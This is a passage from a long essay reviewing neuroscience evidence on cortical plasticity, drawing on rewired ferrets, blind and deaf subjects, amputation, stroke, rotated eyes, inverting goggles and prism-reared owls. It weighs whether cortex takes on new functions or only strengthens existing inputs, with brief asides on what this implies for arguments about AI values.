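The rewired ferrets would have had these waves too, followed by normal sight once their eyes opened. Sharma and colleagues studied them as adults, so their results show that signals from the retina can produce orientation tuning in A1, but not how much of the tuning came from seeing. Visual experience does matter later, at least in V1, where sewing a young ferret's eyelids shut weakens the tuning. Raising rewired ferrets in the dark would help separate the effects of the waves from those of seeing.

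### Transplanted cortex and misrouted optic nerves

Another way to give cortex unfamiliar input is to move the cortex. In 1991 Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary took pieces of visual cortex from rat embryos and grafted them into the touch cortex of newborn rats. Fibres from the touch relay in the thalamus grew into the grafts. The grafted tissue then formed barrels, which are clusters of neurons that each correspond to one whisker. Visual cortex doesn't normally have them. The barrels show that young visual tissue can adopt the layout of touch cortex, but not how well a rat can feel with it.

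Some people are born with part of the input within a single sense rerouted. Normally, the optic nerves meet at the optic chiasm, where about half of the fibres from each eye cross to the other side of the brain. Each hemisphere's V1 therefore receives the opposite half of the visual field from both eyes. In albinism, too many fibres cross, so each V1 also receives part of the visual field on its own side. In the rare people born without a chiasm, no fibres cross, and each V1 receives the entire view of one eye.

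Brain scans show that the map of the extra half lies on top of the usual map in V1 as its mirror image, so a single patch of cortex responds to a place on the left and to the matching place on the right. Even so, people with overlapping maps don't normally mistake something on their left for something on their right. Michael Hoffmann and colleagues, who studied people without a chiasm, proposed in 2012 that the fibres from the thalamus keep their usual layout and that local circuits in the cortex learn to separate the two sets of signals.

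As in the ferrets, the long-distance wiring between the thalamus and the cortex seems to stay much as it was, and local circuits adapt to the input it carries. The human cases are a less extreme test, though, because the visual cortex still receives visual input. Many of these people also have unsteady eyes and poor depth perception, so the adaptation doesn't make their vision normal.

### Whether A1 performed a new computation

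Makin and Krakauer reserve the word "reorganisation" for changes that meet three criteria:

1. The area receives a novel input.
2. It performs a novel computation, one that the same area doesn't perform in a normal animal.
3. The new input and the new computation both make a difference to behaviour.

They argue that no well-known case of plasticity, including the ferrets, meets all three. The surgery supplied the novel input, and they acknowledge that the orientation map looks like a new kind of response. But the behaviour they discuss, detecting a light and telling it from a sound, doesn't require orientation tuning. They conclude that A1 applied a generic computation, signal detection, to a new input. They add that A1 and V1 have similar basic circuits. In both, fibres from the thalamus arrive in the same middle layer, local connections amplify the signal, and inhibition between neighbouring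 neurons sharpens it. Sur's laboratory had itself suggested that primary sensory areas perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations" whatever the sense.

Whether the verdict is right depends partly on what counts as a computation. A1 may well have done nothing new if the word refers to the circuit's basic operations. For example, many neurons in a normal A1 respond more to a rising tone than to a falling one, which is a bit like preferring one direction of movement. But if a computation is defined by what the circuit extracts from its input, then responding to the orientation of an edge is new, because a normal A1 receives no images.

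The maps do count against a weaker explanation, that the apparent takeover only strengthened existing responses. Makin and Krakauer favour this explanation in many other cases. But A1 in Sharma's two normal control animals gave no measurable response to the stripes. The sideways connections in rewired A1 also ran at right angles to their usual direction and formed three times as many patches, which strengthening existing responses wouldn't cause. Makin and Krakauer accept that sensory input can shape the organisation of cortex early in development.

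Their argument is stronger on the third criterion. The striped patterns tested more than the detection of a light, but an animal could tell coarse stripes from fine ones without knowing which way they ran. A better test would be to train rewired ferrets to distinguish vertical from horizontal stripes using only the rewired pathway, then destroy A1 and see whether they lose the ability. Without that test, the orientation map shows that A1 can represent something new, but not that the animal uses the information.

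Makin and Krakauer's reading is also partly compatible with Hawkins and Cannell's views. If A1 can process images because it works in much the same way as V1, that supports the idea of a common cortical algorithm, at least for the primary sensory areas. It doesn't support the further claim that any patch of cortex could do any job. Makin and Krakauer point out that the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, lacks the features that A1 and V1 share. They call it an open question whether it could have learned to process visual input, and nobody has sent retinal input there. Their general conclusion that cortex is never pluripotent, even in early development, also goes beyond the ferret evidence, because an experiment on two similar areas can't show what would happen in a very different one.

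### Learnability and generalisation in the ferrets

The ferrets provide good evidence that a primary sensory area can learn to process another sense's signals well enough to guide simple behaviour, provided that the signals arrive very early in life and in an orderly form. The rewiring left the ferrets with blurrier vision and poorer hearing. Anyone who thinks that evolution builds a dedicated edge detector only into V1 has to explain the orientation maps in A1. But the experiments varied the architecture very little, since they compared one primary sensory area with another.

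The light-or-sound experiment comes closest to a test of generalisation. After training with the normal hemisphere, a ferret could have treated activity in its rewired A1 as a light, because it came from the eye, or as a sound, because it occurred in hearing cortex. It treated the activity as a light, so the input mattered more than the location. However, the ferret had lived with the rewired pathway since infancy and had plenty of time to learn that this activity went with things it could also see normally. That experience may already have ruled out treating the activity as a sound.

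The maps offer weaker evidence in the opposite direction. A1 and V1 reached equally sharp tuning with different layouts, which suggests that the tissue can influence which of several workable solutions a brain develops. But the W cells might explain some of the difference, and nobody has shown that the layout affects how a ferret behaves in an unfamiliar situation.

The surgeons did not deliberately change the ferrets' reward circuits, and the experimenters never compared what rewired and normal ferrets wanted, so the results provide no evidence about values.

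## Missing input: cortex after blindness, deafness, amputation and stroke

Surgeons gave the hearing cortex a new input in the ferret experiments, but the visual cortex of a child born blind has to develop with whatever signals the rest of the brain sends it. More than a third of the primate cortex has some part in vision, according to *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Brain scans show that the visual cortex is still active in blind people. Neuroscientists disagree about whether it takes on new jobs or just responds more strongly to faint signals that would have reached it anyway.

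### Braille in the visual cortex

In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues scanned people who had been blind from an early age while they read Braille. The scans showed activity in parts of the occipital cortex, the region at the back of the head that contains V1 and the surrounding visual areas. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* cites the result as evidence that the cortex is a blank slate at birth, and that visual tissue had taken over work that touch cortex normally does.

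A scan can show that tissue is active during reading, but not that reading depends on it. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues tested this with transcranial magnetic stimulation. A coil held against the head delivers magnetic pulses that disturb the tissue underneath. Blind people made twice as many errors reading Braille when the pulses were aimed at the back of the head as when they were aimed into the air.

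*Against cortical reorganisation*, the critique by Makin and Krakauer, raises doubts about this experiment. The pulses disrupted reading more over visual cortex than over the touch and movement area for the reading hand, which is odd if visual cortex was only helping with touch. A later experiment found that pulses over V1 also disrupt blind people's processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have come from interference with language. Repeated pulses also affect tissue beyond the target, so the errors may not have come from disrupting V1.

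If anything, the second doubt makes the finding stranger. Sight and touch both deal with shapes in space, but word meanings don't. If V1 does contribute to language, its new function differs more from its usual one than if it helped people feel dots.

Blind people also tend to have a finer sense of touch than sighted people, and practice is a simpler explanation for this than the extra cortex. When blind and sighted people trained on the same touch task for up to four days, the difference between the groups disappeared.

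### Language and number in people born blind

In 2011 Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that the left visual cortex of people born blind processes language. Earlier studies had found some activity there during verbal tasks but hadn't shown that it was full language processing (MIT News). Bedny later scanned 19 blind and 40 sighted children aged 4 to 17. The blind children's visual regions responded to sound, especially speech, by early childhood (Medical Xpress, 2015), so the response doesn't take decades to develop.

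The responses depend on what the person hears. Xiao and colleagues report that in people born blind, visual cortex is more active for meaningful words and for grammatically complicated sentences, and that people with stronger responses tend to do better on grammar tests. Similar tasks don't engage visual cortex in sighted people. Arithmetic gives comparable results. *Blind use visual cortex to process numbers* (Simkovic, 2016) describes a study from Bedny's laboratory in which blind and sighted people had the same brain network for numerical reasoning, but the blind people's visual cortex also took part.

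In *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017), Bedny proposed that areas of human cortex are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that each could take on a wide range of unrelated functions. The term comes from biology, where a pluripotent stem cell can become almost any kind of tissue. An area's function depends on the signals it receives as it develops. V1 normally receives many signals from the eyes. Without them, the dominant signals come from frontal and parietal areas, which handle language, number and planning.

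This proposal predicts that different parts of a blind person's visual cortex should specialise in different kinds of thinking, according to a research grant summary on Grantome. Some evidence supports this. Activity in the parts that respond to language rises and falls with activity in language areas of the frontal lobe, while activity in the parts that respond to arithmetic does so with number areas of the parietal lobe. These links are generally stronger in people born blind than in people who lost their sight as adults, as one would expect if the signals matter most during development.

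The links between V1 and the frontal and parietal lobes also vary much more among blind people than among sighted people. Each person's pattern stays much the same over about two years, so the differences aren't measurement noise. The strength of V1's link to the left frontal lobe was related to years of education, though this is only a correlation. These findings suggest that shared visual experience normally makes people's brains more alike, and that the inherited wiring leaves room for several outcomes when that experience is missing.

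### Specialised response or general effort

Complicated sentences and hard sums both require effort. Other researchers gave the same blind people easy and hard versions of several tasks, and found that difficulty raised activity across much of the occipital cortex. The spots where difficulty had the largest effect in one task also showed the effect in the others. Visual cortex in blind people may therefore have joined a general network for demanding tasks instead of learning grammar or arithmetic.

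Xiao and colleagues point out that the two kinds of experiment have opposite weaknesses. Comparing a sentence task with a number task may mix up content with difficulty, while comparing hard with easy versions can find effort but can't rule out specialisation. Some invented scores for two patches of cortex show why:

| Patch | Easy sentence | Hard sentence | Easy sum | Hard sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
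| Specialised for language | 6 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Responds to any effort | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Both patches respond more to the hard version of each task, so comparing hard with easy would not distinguish them. A careless comparison of language with number, using a hard sentence and an easy sum, would not distinguish them either, because both respond more to the sentence. An easy sentence and a hard sum do distinguish them, since the language patch scores 6 for the sentence and 3 for the sum, while the effort patch scores 3 and 7.

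### Regions for faces, bodies and places

Other research finds that much of a blind person's visual cortex keeps its usual layout. Sighted people have patches on the underside of the brain that respond most to particular kinds of things, such as faces, bodies, places or written words. These patches lie in roughly the same positions in everyone. The best known is the fusiform face area, which responds much more to faces than to other objects.

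In 2009 Bradford Mahon and colleagues asked sighted people and three people born blind to judge the sizes of things from what they heard. In both groups, the inner part of this region responded more to inanimate things than to animals. Three blind people is a very small sample, but larger studies followed.

Van den Hurk and colleagues compared 14 people born blind with 20 sighted controls in *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex does not require visual experience* (2017). The blind participants heard sounds related to faces (such as laughing and chewing), bodies, scenes and objects. The controls heard the sounds and saw pictures from the same four categories. Activity patterns in the blind participants' ventral visual cortex could predict which category a sighted person was looking at, so the pattern that laughter produces in a blind person resembles the one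 that a picture of a face produces in a sighted person. The result held for participants born without eyes. The primary visual and auditory cortices also carried information about the sounds, but their patterns didn't generalize from hearing to sight.

Touch gives a similar result. In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) scanned 15 people born blind and 15 sighted people as they felt 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes. Touching faces activated the usual face area in individual blind participants, about as strongly as in sighted participants. The results also count against two explanations for the area's position. One is that the area receives signals from the centre of the retina, where the image of a face usually falls, but the blind participants had never had such signals. The other is that the area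 prefers curved shapes, but it responded no more to spheres and eggs than to cubes.

The area's connections were a better guide. For each person, the researchers measured how closely activity in the area matched activity elsewhere in the brain. MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind* reports that a model trained on these measurements in sighted people could predict where the face response would lie in blind people, and that a model trained on blind people could do the same for sighted people. Connections to the frontal and parietal lobes may matter most.

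V1 also keeps some of its usual organization. In people born without eyes, activity in V1 still matches activity in neighbouring visual areas as though all of them contained a map of the retina. These people never had working retinas, so the waves of retinal activity that may have helped the ferrets probably don't explain this match.

Faces may still play a part in building a face area. Blind people hear voices and touch faces, and know how much both matter. According to Massive Science, monkeys raised without ever seeing a face had no face patches at six months, though their patches for hands and bodies were roughly normal. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* takes such results to mean that evolution supplied a general-purpose architecture and that experience produces the specialised regions. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* reports that this part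 of the human brain already holds information about categories at that age, but by then infants have had two months of looking at faces.

These findings could fit together if wiring determines where a face region forms, but some experience of faces is needed for it to form at all. This is a guess, because the monkeys and the blind volunteers differ in species, age and experience. If it is right, a version of the generalisation question is settled by architecture here, because wiring explains why the same patch of cortex learns about faces in nearly everybody when many patches might be able to.

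A region's function can also change while its location stays the same. In sighted people, the area for written words responds to the shapes of letters. It is also active when blind people read Braille. Although this seems to be the same function performed by touch, *The role of the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex in speech processing* suggests that the area may be processing language more generally, because blind people's visual cortex may already belong to the language network before they learn to read. Activity in the same area therefore doesn't prove that its function is the same.

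### Deaf cats

Deaf cats allow a more direct test, because experimenters can silence a patch of a cat's cortex by cooling it and then let it recover. Makin and Krakauer describe a 2010 experiment in which Stephen Lomber and colleagues compared three deaf adult cats with three hearing ones on a wide range of visual tasks. The deaf cats did better only at locating things at the far edge of their vision and at detecting motion. Cooling a hearing area that normally helps to locate sounds removed their advantage in locating things by sight, and cooling another hearing area removed their advantage in detecting motion. In both cases the deaf cats fell only to the level of the hearing cats, and the cooling did not harm the hearing cats' vision.

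A second team, led by Alex Meredith, studied three cats that had been deaf since they were eight days old. Cooling one of their higher hearing areas almost eliminated their ability to locate things by sight on the side opposite the cooled area. In hearing cats, the same cooling impaired only the ability to locate sounds.

Makin and Krakauer see continuity in these results because the auditory areas were still locating things, and some neurons there respond to light in hearing cats too. Cooling an ordinary visual area abolished the same ability in both deaf and hearing cats, so auditory cortex had not replaced visual cortex. They are right about that, but the second experiment also shows a real change. Deaf cats could barely do the visual task without the auditory area, which hearing cats did not need for it.

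Cooling A1 made no difference to the deaf cats' vision. In the ferrets, A1 could guide vision once it received signals from the retina. The species differ, but the contrast suggests that wiring, more than tissue, keeps a deaf cat's A1 from supporting vision. A cortical area may be able to learn something but never do so because its usual connections don't bring it the data.

The hearing cortex of deaf animals also remains able to respond to sound. Researchers gave adult cats cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve. One of the areas that had contributed to the deaf cats' vision responded to sound about as well in deaf cats as in hearing ones, and only a few of its neurons still responded to light. If vision had taken over the area, its response to sound should have been weaker.

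### Amputation

The touch cortex contains a map of the body, with the hand next to the face. In 1991 researchers reported that after monkeys lost the nerve supply from an arm, the hand area of the map came to respond to touch on the lower face. Textbooks presented this as proof that even adult cortex can change its function.

Later experiments traced the new signals to the brainstem. Temporarily silencing the brainstem relay for the hand abolished the face responses in the hand area of the cortex, but silencing the cortex's face area did not. The hand area was therefore receiving input from its usual relay, which had begun to carry signals from the face. *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* notes that the responses were also much weaker than those in the face area.

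Some of the apparent takeover comes from the way researchers draw maps. They usually label each spot with the body part that activates it most. Suppose a spot responds to the index finger with a strength of 10, to the middle finger with 6 and to the thumb with 5. The map labels it "index finger". After someone loses that finger, the researchers can test only the others, so they relabel the spot "middle finger", even though its response to the middle finger is still 6. When a team numbed people's index fingers to imitate amputation, the neighbouring fingers seemed to take over the index finger's area. The team got the same result from scans made before the numbing by leaving the index finger out of the analysis.

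Until recently, nobody had scanned the same people's brains before and after an amputation. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) reports scans of three adults who lost an arm for medical reasons, and of 16 people with both arms. The team scanned each of the three twice before the operation and again three and six months after it. One had a final scan at a year and a half, and another at five years. During the scans, participants tapped their fingers, pursed their lips and flexed their toes. After the operation, the three amputees moved their phantom fingers. Muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted as they did so, and attempting a movement activated the cortex in a way that imagining it did not, which shows that they weren't just imagining the movements.

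The maps of the hand and lips stayed largely the same. The researchers trained a classifier on the scans from before amputation to identify which finger a person was moving, then tested it on phantom movements. It was right about 90% of the time for two participants, 18 months and six months after amputation. For the third, it was right 67% of the time after five years, which is above chance, and this person had struggled to control the hand even before the operation. Activity from the lips did not spread into the hand area in these three people or in 26 others who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

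On some measures, the fingers seemed to have become slightly harder to tell apart, so small changes are possible. The study is very small, and Makin is among its authors. But it compares people with their own earlier scans, which removes the main weakness of the older human research. *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination Observed*, for example, reports that stroking the face produced feelings in the missing hand in 42.1% of people who had lost an arm, and infers that the touch cortex had changed. Experimenters who added suitable controls found such feelings just as often in people with both hands.

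Stability after amputation is weaker evidence for innate maps than it may appear, because these adults had used their hands for decades and learning could have shaped the maps that survived. The researchers who studied them suggest that commands to move the phantom hand help maintain the maps. They also mention that other researchers have seen the maps change in children who lost a limb.

### Recovery after stroke

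Many researchers think that patients recover from a stroke because surviving neurons take over the work of dead ones. *Aberrant cortical activity, functional connectivity, and neural assembly architecture after photothrombotic stroke* describes this as the usual view, in which the brain's maps of the body shift into tissue near the damage.

In *Barrel cortex plasticity after photothrombotic stroke involves potentiating responses of pre-existing circuits* (2021), Zeiger, Marosi and colleagues tested whether individual neurons in the mouse cortex change function after a stroke. They studied barrels, clusters of neurons that each respond mainly to one whisker. They induced a stroke that destroyed the barrel for one whisker, C1, and tracked the surrounding neurons with a microscope. Even in healthy mice, some neurons in neighbouring barrels respond to C1, and the number of these neurons did not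 increase after the stroke. When the researchers plucked all the other whiskers to make the mice rely on C1, the neurons that already responded to it responded more strongly, but their number still did not increase.

Some evidence also supports the usual view. *Homotopic contralesional excitation suppresses spontaneous circuit repair and global network reconnections* reports that untreated mice were using both forelimbs normally again four weeks after a stroke. Mice that had received repeated stimulation of the undamaged hemisphere had not recovered normal use, and their maps had shifted less. But the stimulation might have disrupted recovery and the maps separately. A low-resolution map can also shift without any neuron changing its function, because existing neurons may simply respond more strongly.

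Monkeys can recover without the shift. After small strokes in the hand area of the movement cortex, monkeys that trained intensively regained their dexterity in three to four weeks, and the map of the hand expanded into elbow and shoulder territory. Other monkeys recovered without training in about two months, while their finger territory shrank. If recovery can accompany either change, the map's expansion does not cause it.

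Children who have a stroke around the time of birth often have lifelong disabilities, even though the cortex should be best able to reassign functions at that age. Language is a partial exception. Some children who lose much of the left hemisphere's language areas go on to speak normally, using the matching areas on the right. Makin and Krakauer question whether this is reassignment, because the right hemisphere already does some language work in nearly everyone. Strokes on the right can also impair language development, and a few healthy people process language mainly on that side. Adults also rely more on the right hemisphere after a stroke on the left, but they recover much less than children do.

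This weakens one of Quintin Pope's observations, that people with a single hemisphere since infancy behave almost like everyone else. Their brains differ greatly from normal ones in size, but the remaining hemisphere is the closest existing match to the missing one, so these cases don't show that a really different architecture would lead to the same behaviour.

### Whether stronger inputs explain everything

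Makin and Krakauer explain nearly all these cases the same way. Every cortical area receives many inputs, and a dominant one masks the rest. When that input stops, inhibition weakens and neurons become more sensitive, partly because they adjust to keep their overall activity steady. Inputs that were there all along become detectable, and practice strengthens the useful ones. The area still does the kind of processing it would have done if the dominant input had continued.

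This explanation works well for amputation and for the mouse whiskers, and studies of sighted people also support it. In *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, Mattioni and colleagues found that sounds produce distinguishable patterns in the visual cortex of sighted people, though blind people's patterns for sounds were more like those that sight produces. Sighted people who learn Braille by touch also start to use their visual area for written words. Children who gain sight after years of blindness can see something immediately, which would be surprising if other functions had fully occupied their visual cortex.

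Responses to grammar and arithmetic are harder to explain. Bedny and her colleagues still defend the stronger claim, most recently in Saccone, Tian and Bedny's *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* (2024). In a 2026 review, Xiao and colleagues, including Tian, accept Makin and Krakauer's three criteria as a reasonable test for reorganisation in the strict sense. But they argue that strengthening weak inputs doesn't seem enough to explain why visual cortex responds to the type of task or its difficulty.

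That reply is not decisive. A language area in the frontal lobe might work harder on complicated sentences and send some of its activity to V1. V1 would then also be more active for those sentences, even if it did nothing useful with the signal. Singh, Phillips and colleagues (2018) raise a related possibility in *Why Does the Cortex Reorganize After Sensory Loss?*: the cortex may change to avoid harmful effects of losing its input, rather than to improve any ability.

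The defenders have a better argument from development. In infants, the visual area next to V1 is linked more strongly to the front of the brain than to the areas for hearing, touch and movement. This pattern is closer to that of adults born blind than to that of sighted adults, so part of the difference between the two groups arises because sight changes the brain. The finding fits Makin and Krakauer's view, since the route from the frontal lobe exists from the start. But the route doesn't determine what the tissue at the end of it will learn to do with the signals.

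The two sides agree that what flexible tissue learns still depends on the wiring plan, which matters for the argument about AI values. Even on Bedny's account, V1 comes to process language because long-distance connections bring it signals from language areas. This is similar to Cannell's point that visual areas form where visual input arrives.

### What would separate the two accounts

The dispute is about whether visual cortex in people born blind computes something about language or only receives a copy of the result. Researchers could first use the kind of comparison in the invented table to find a patch that responds to grammar and not to effort in general. They could then disturb that patch with pulses while the person listens to complicated sentences. Disturbing a patch that only receives a copy would not affect comprehension. So if the person understands the sentences less well but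 does equally hard sums as well as before, and if the same pulses leave sighted people unaffected, the patch is contributing to language.

Makin and Krakauer could still reply that the ability was latent in everyone. If so, the same patch of cortex in sighted people should carry at least faint information about grammar. If sensitive scans found that information, with the same structure as in blind people, the strengthening of a latent ability would be the better explanation. If repeated searches found none, even when sighted people's eyes were covered to reduce visual input, the case for a new function would be much stronger.

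Xiao and colleagues propose testing whether the information in a person's visual cortex predicts how well that person performs. This would help, but the prediction could succeed even if visual cortex only echoes the language network, because a person with a better language network might also produce a stronger echo. They also point out that few researchers have studied blind children or followed the same people as they develop. Scans that began in infancy could show whether a blind child's visual cortex responds to grammar as soon as the child starts to understand sentences, or only after years of hearing and using them.

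## Distorted and late input: rotated eyes, inverting goggles and restored sight

Turning an image upside down, or showing it to an animal later in life than usual, destroys none of its information, so a learner that could handle any input should eventually adapt to both. Frogs, cats, owls and people adapt to very different degrees, partly because some distortions are much easier to undo than others.

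A brain could cope with an upside-down image by keeping its map of the retina and relabelling it, so that activity which used to send the hand up now sends it down, but if someone shuffled the points of the image, the brain would have to rebuild the map. Similarly, if a printing error moves every theatre ticket ten seats to the left, an usher needs only one rule to seat everybody correctly, but if the seat numbers are shuffled, the usher needs a complete list.

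### Frogs and cats with rotated eyes

In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs and newts and turned their eyes upside down in the sockets. Unlike mammals, these animals can regrow the optic nerve. Their sight returned, but the frogs struck downward at flies above them and never learned to correct their aim, however often they missed.

Sperry (1963), in *Chemoaffinity in the orderly growth of nerve fiber patterns and connections*, explained such results with chemical labels. Each fibre from the retina carries a label and grows toward brain cells with a matching one. Because chemistry guided the regrowing fibres, not experience, they restored the old map from a tangled state even though that map was now wrong.

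This map is in the optic tectum, a midbrain structure that corresponds to the superior colliculus in mammals. Frogs have no layered cortex like ours, so someone who thinks cortex is uniquely flexible can reply that Sperry's frogs lacked the relevant tissue. The frog's brain also has some flexibility. Each side of the tectum also receives signals from the eye on its own side, through an indirect relay. *Abnormal visual input leads to development of abnormal axon trajectories in frogs* reports that if experimenters rotate one eye of a tadpole, the fibres from this relay change their layout so that the two eyes' maps match again.

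Cats do have the relevant tissue, but they did not do much better. When researchers rotated the eyes of kittens and adult cats, neither group adjusted its behaviour, and within a few days the animals had almost stopped using their eyes. Neurons in V1 became less responsive and less selective. The adults' neurons recovered once normal vision returned, but the kittens' did not. The kittens' greater plasticity seems to have let the distorted input do lasting damage.

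Findings in cats are mixed. Another team reported in 1976 that cats compensated in their behaviour after early rotation of one eye. *Plasticity in the Cat Visual System* describes some adjustment in the V1 cells that send signals down to the midbrain. In cats whose eyes differed in rotation by about 90 degrees in total, many of these cells came to prefer nearly the same direction of movement through either eye. Most other properties of V1 resembled what earlier researchers had found in cats with one rotated eye.

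### Inverting goggles

In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore a short tube of lenses over one eye that turned his view upside down and swapped left and right. Sachse, Beermann and colleagues (2017) recount in *The world is upside down* that he had moments of upright vision after 87 hours with the device.

From the 1930s to the 1950s, Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler ran much longer experiments at the University of Innsbruck. Kohler wore reversing spectacles for 124 days. According to Sachse and colleagues, wearers of the inverting goggles typically went through three phases. For about three days everything looked upside down, and they held a cup the wrong way up while someone tried to fill it. By the fifth day, things could suddenly look upright if the wearer traced them with a hand. From the sixth day, upright vision was permanent and behaviour was "perfectly correct". When they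 took the goggles off, the world looked upside down for a few minutes.

Researchers in Frankfurt tried to reproduce this in 1999, but none of the four men they tested reported upright vision. The men, three of them members of the research team, wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days. By the third day they could walk without a stick, and later they rode bicycles and found their way around a crowded department store. But fine movements stayed slow, and copying an object with building bricks still took twice as long as normal on the last day.

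Besides taking the men's own accounts, the team tested their vision with shaded discs. A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, because people tend to assume that light comes from above. The same disc looks like a hollow when it is upside down. If the men's brains had turned the image upright, they should have seen bumps and hollows as they did without the goggles. Three kept seeing the reverse, and the fourth gave increasingly mixed answers from the fifth day. All four also continued to read a sentence faster when it was upside down on the page, which, through the goggles, gave it the normal orientation on the retina.

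Brain scans showed no inversion of the map in V1. The researchers measured the share of points on the map that still represented roughly the same part of the visual field as before. An inversion would have brought that share close to zero, but it was between 64.5% and 86%. Variation between scans can explain why it was below 100%.

The shading test could have missed a change at a later stage of visual processing, because the visual system probably works out shape from shading early on. Still, the reading test and the men's own reports agree with its result, and earlier experimenters hadn't used such tests to check their wearers' claims. The Frankfurt team also notes that the Innsbruck wearers often described an ambiguous image, which looked upright or inverted depending on the context. But Sachse and colleagues report an after-effect that suggests a real change in perception, and ten days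 of wearing goggles can't show what happens over four months. The evidence best supports the view that adults quickly relearn how to act on an inverted image, while the map in V1 stays as it was.

A stronger claim of cortical change rests on a study of monkeys that wore goggles swapping left and right. After six weeks, 43 of 119 cells in V1 responded to both sides of the visual field instead of only the opposite side. Sachse and colleagues cite this as plasticity, but the Frankfurt team thought it looked more like deterioration, because the cells had no preferred orientation or direction of movement.

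The mathematical simplicity of a distortion is a poor guide to how easily a brain will learn it, and adults hardly adapt at all to some simple ones. The psychologist Stuart Anstis wore goggles that reversed light and dark, as in a photographic negative. Discover's *The Vision Thing* reports that he adapted very little in three days, and that a colleague who wore them for eight days fared no better. Anstis was surprised, because all the information was still there and the change amounted to "reversing the signs in an equation". Objects still appeared in their usual places, so he could reach and walk as before, but he had to reinterpret every patch of light.

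### Barn owls raised with prisms

Young barn owls adapt more thoroughly. An owl finds a mouse in the dark partly by comparing when a sound reaches each ear. A sound from straight ahead reaches both ears at once, and each degree to one side adds roughly 2.5 microseconds between the two arrivals. Each owl has to learn exactly which delay matches which direction, because heads differ in size and shape.

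Eric Knudsen's laboratory at Stanford fitted owls with prisms that shifted everything they saw by 23 degrees. Owls can barely move their eyes, so they couldn't compensate by looking sideways. Over several weeks, young owls learned to turn toward a sound so that its source came into view through the prisms. Midbrain neurons that had responded best to one difference in a sound's arrival time at the two ears came to respond to another, up to nearly 60 microseconds away. When the experimenters removed the prisms, the owls at first kept turning by the shifted amount and missed the source.

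Moving either map could have corrected the mismatch between the owl's eyes and ears. In the midbrain, the hearing map moved to match the visual map, even though the prisms had made vision wrong. This happened because fibres run from the optic tectum, which has a map of visual space, back to the area where the hearing map forms. These fibres are in place before the owl hatches. When researchers destroyed a small part of the tectum, the matching part of the hearing map stopped adjusting, while the rest continued to shift. In this small case of the generalisation question, the architecture determined which map changed.

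The normal map also has a built-in advantage. Prism-reared owls grew new fibres to support the shifted map, but they kept the normal connections, even if they had worn prisms since their eyes opened. Inhibition suppressed the normal connections, and when researchers blocked it with a drug, responses to the normal time differences reappeared at once. In owls that had learned a shifted map and then returned to normal vision, blocking inhibition did not bring back the learned responses, so experience had eliminated the learned connections rather than just suppressing them.

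Adult owls given the same 23-degree prisms hardly adjusted, but this limit depends on how the owls live and how experimenters introduce the shift. *Brain Plasticity and Disease* reports that the sensitive period ended at about 70 days of age for owls in individual cages and at about 200 days for owls that lived in groups in larger, richer rooms. In *Incremental training increases the plasticity of the auditory space map* (2002), Knudsen's laboratory increased the shift in small steps, and the adults' maps changed. Adults that had learned a new map this way could later regain it after a single large shift. Adults that had learned a shifted map when young could also relearn it. So a circuit that fails to learn something from one schedule of data may still learn it from another.

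All of this happens in the midbrain, so it isn't direct evidence about cortex. It does show that flexible learning isn't unique to cortex, and that a circuit can be very adaptable along one dimension and strongly biased along others. *The plastic ear and perceptual relearning in auditory spatial perception* describes a similar adjustment in mammals. When experimenters cut a muscle of one eye in newborn ferrets, which shifted that eye's view, the hearing map in the superior colliculus shifted to match.

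### Learning to hear with new ears

People judge the height of a sound's source mainly from how the folds of the outer ear strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. In *Relearning sound localization with new ears* (1998), Hofman and colleagues changed this pattern by fitting moulds into the ears of four adults, who wore them almost continuously for up to six weeks. At first they were very bad at judging the source's height, but they could still tell left from right. Their accuracy recovered over the following weeks without special training.

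When the moulds came out, the volunteers could immediately locate sounds as well as before. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, concludes that the human brain can store several maps of sound and switch between them. The owls' old habits, by contrast, took time to return after the prisms came off. The volunteers' recovery also shows that adults don't always need small steps, though the moulds altered only one set of cues and the volunteers could still use vision to correct mistakes.

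Good performance doesn't prove that an animal has learned to use the distorted signal. If a plug makes every sound 20 decibels quieter in one ear, a sound from straight ahead will be 20 decibels louder in the other. *Developmental plasticity of spatial hearing following asymmetric hearing loss* calls one solution cue remapping, in which the animal learns that this difference now means "straight ahead". But the animal could also ignore the difference and rely on the frequency pattern in the open ear.

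Adult ferrets with one ear plugged mostly learned to work around the distorted input instead of decoding it. *Training-Induced Plasticity of Auditory Localization in Adult Mammals* reports that they recovered much of their accuracy with training. When the experimenters then altered the frequency pattern in the open ear, the trained ferrets became as inaccurate as on the day they received the plug. The same change affected control animals much less.

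### One eye closed

A critical period is a stretch of early life in which experience shapes a circuit far more than it can later. In the best-known example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed shut one eye of newborn kittens and opened it several months later. The kittens could barely see with that eye. *Against cortical reorganisation* recounts that the vast majority of the V1 neurons Hubel and Wiesel recorded responded only to the other eye. The same procedure had far less effect on an adult cat.

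Closing one of a kitten's eyes has the greatest effect at four to five weeks of age, according to *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens*, and the effect becomes negligible somewhere between four and eight months. Makin and Krakauer do not regard the resulting change in V1 as reorganisation. Many V1 neurons in a normal cat already respond to both eyes to different degrees, so closing one eye can change how strongly they respond to each without giving the tissue a new kind of function.

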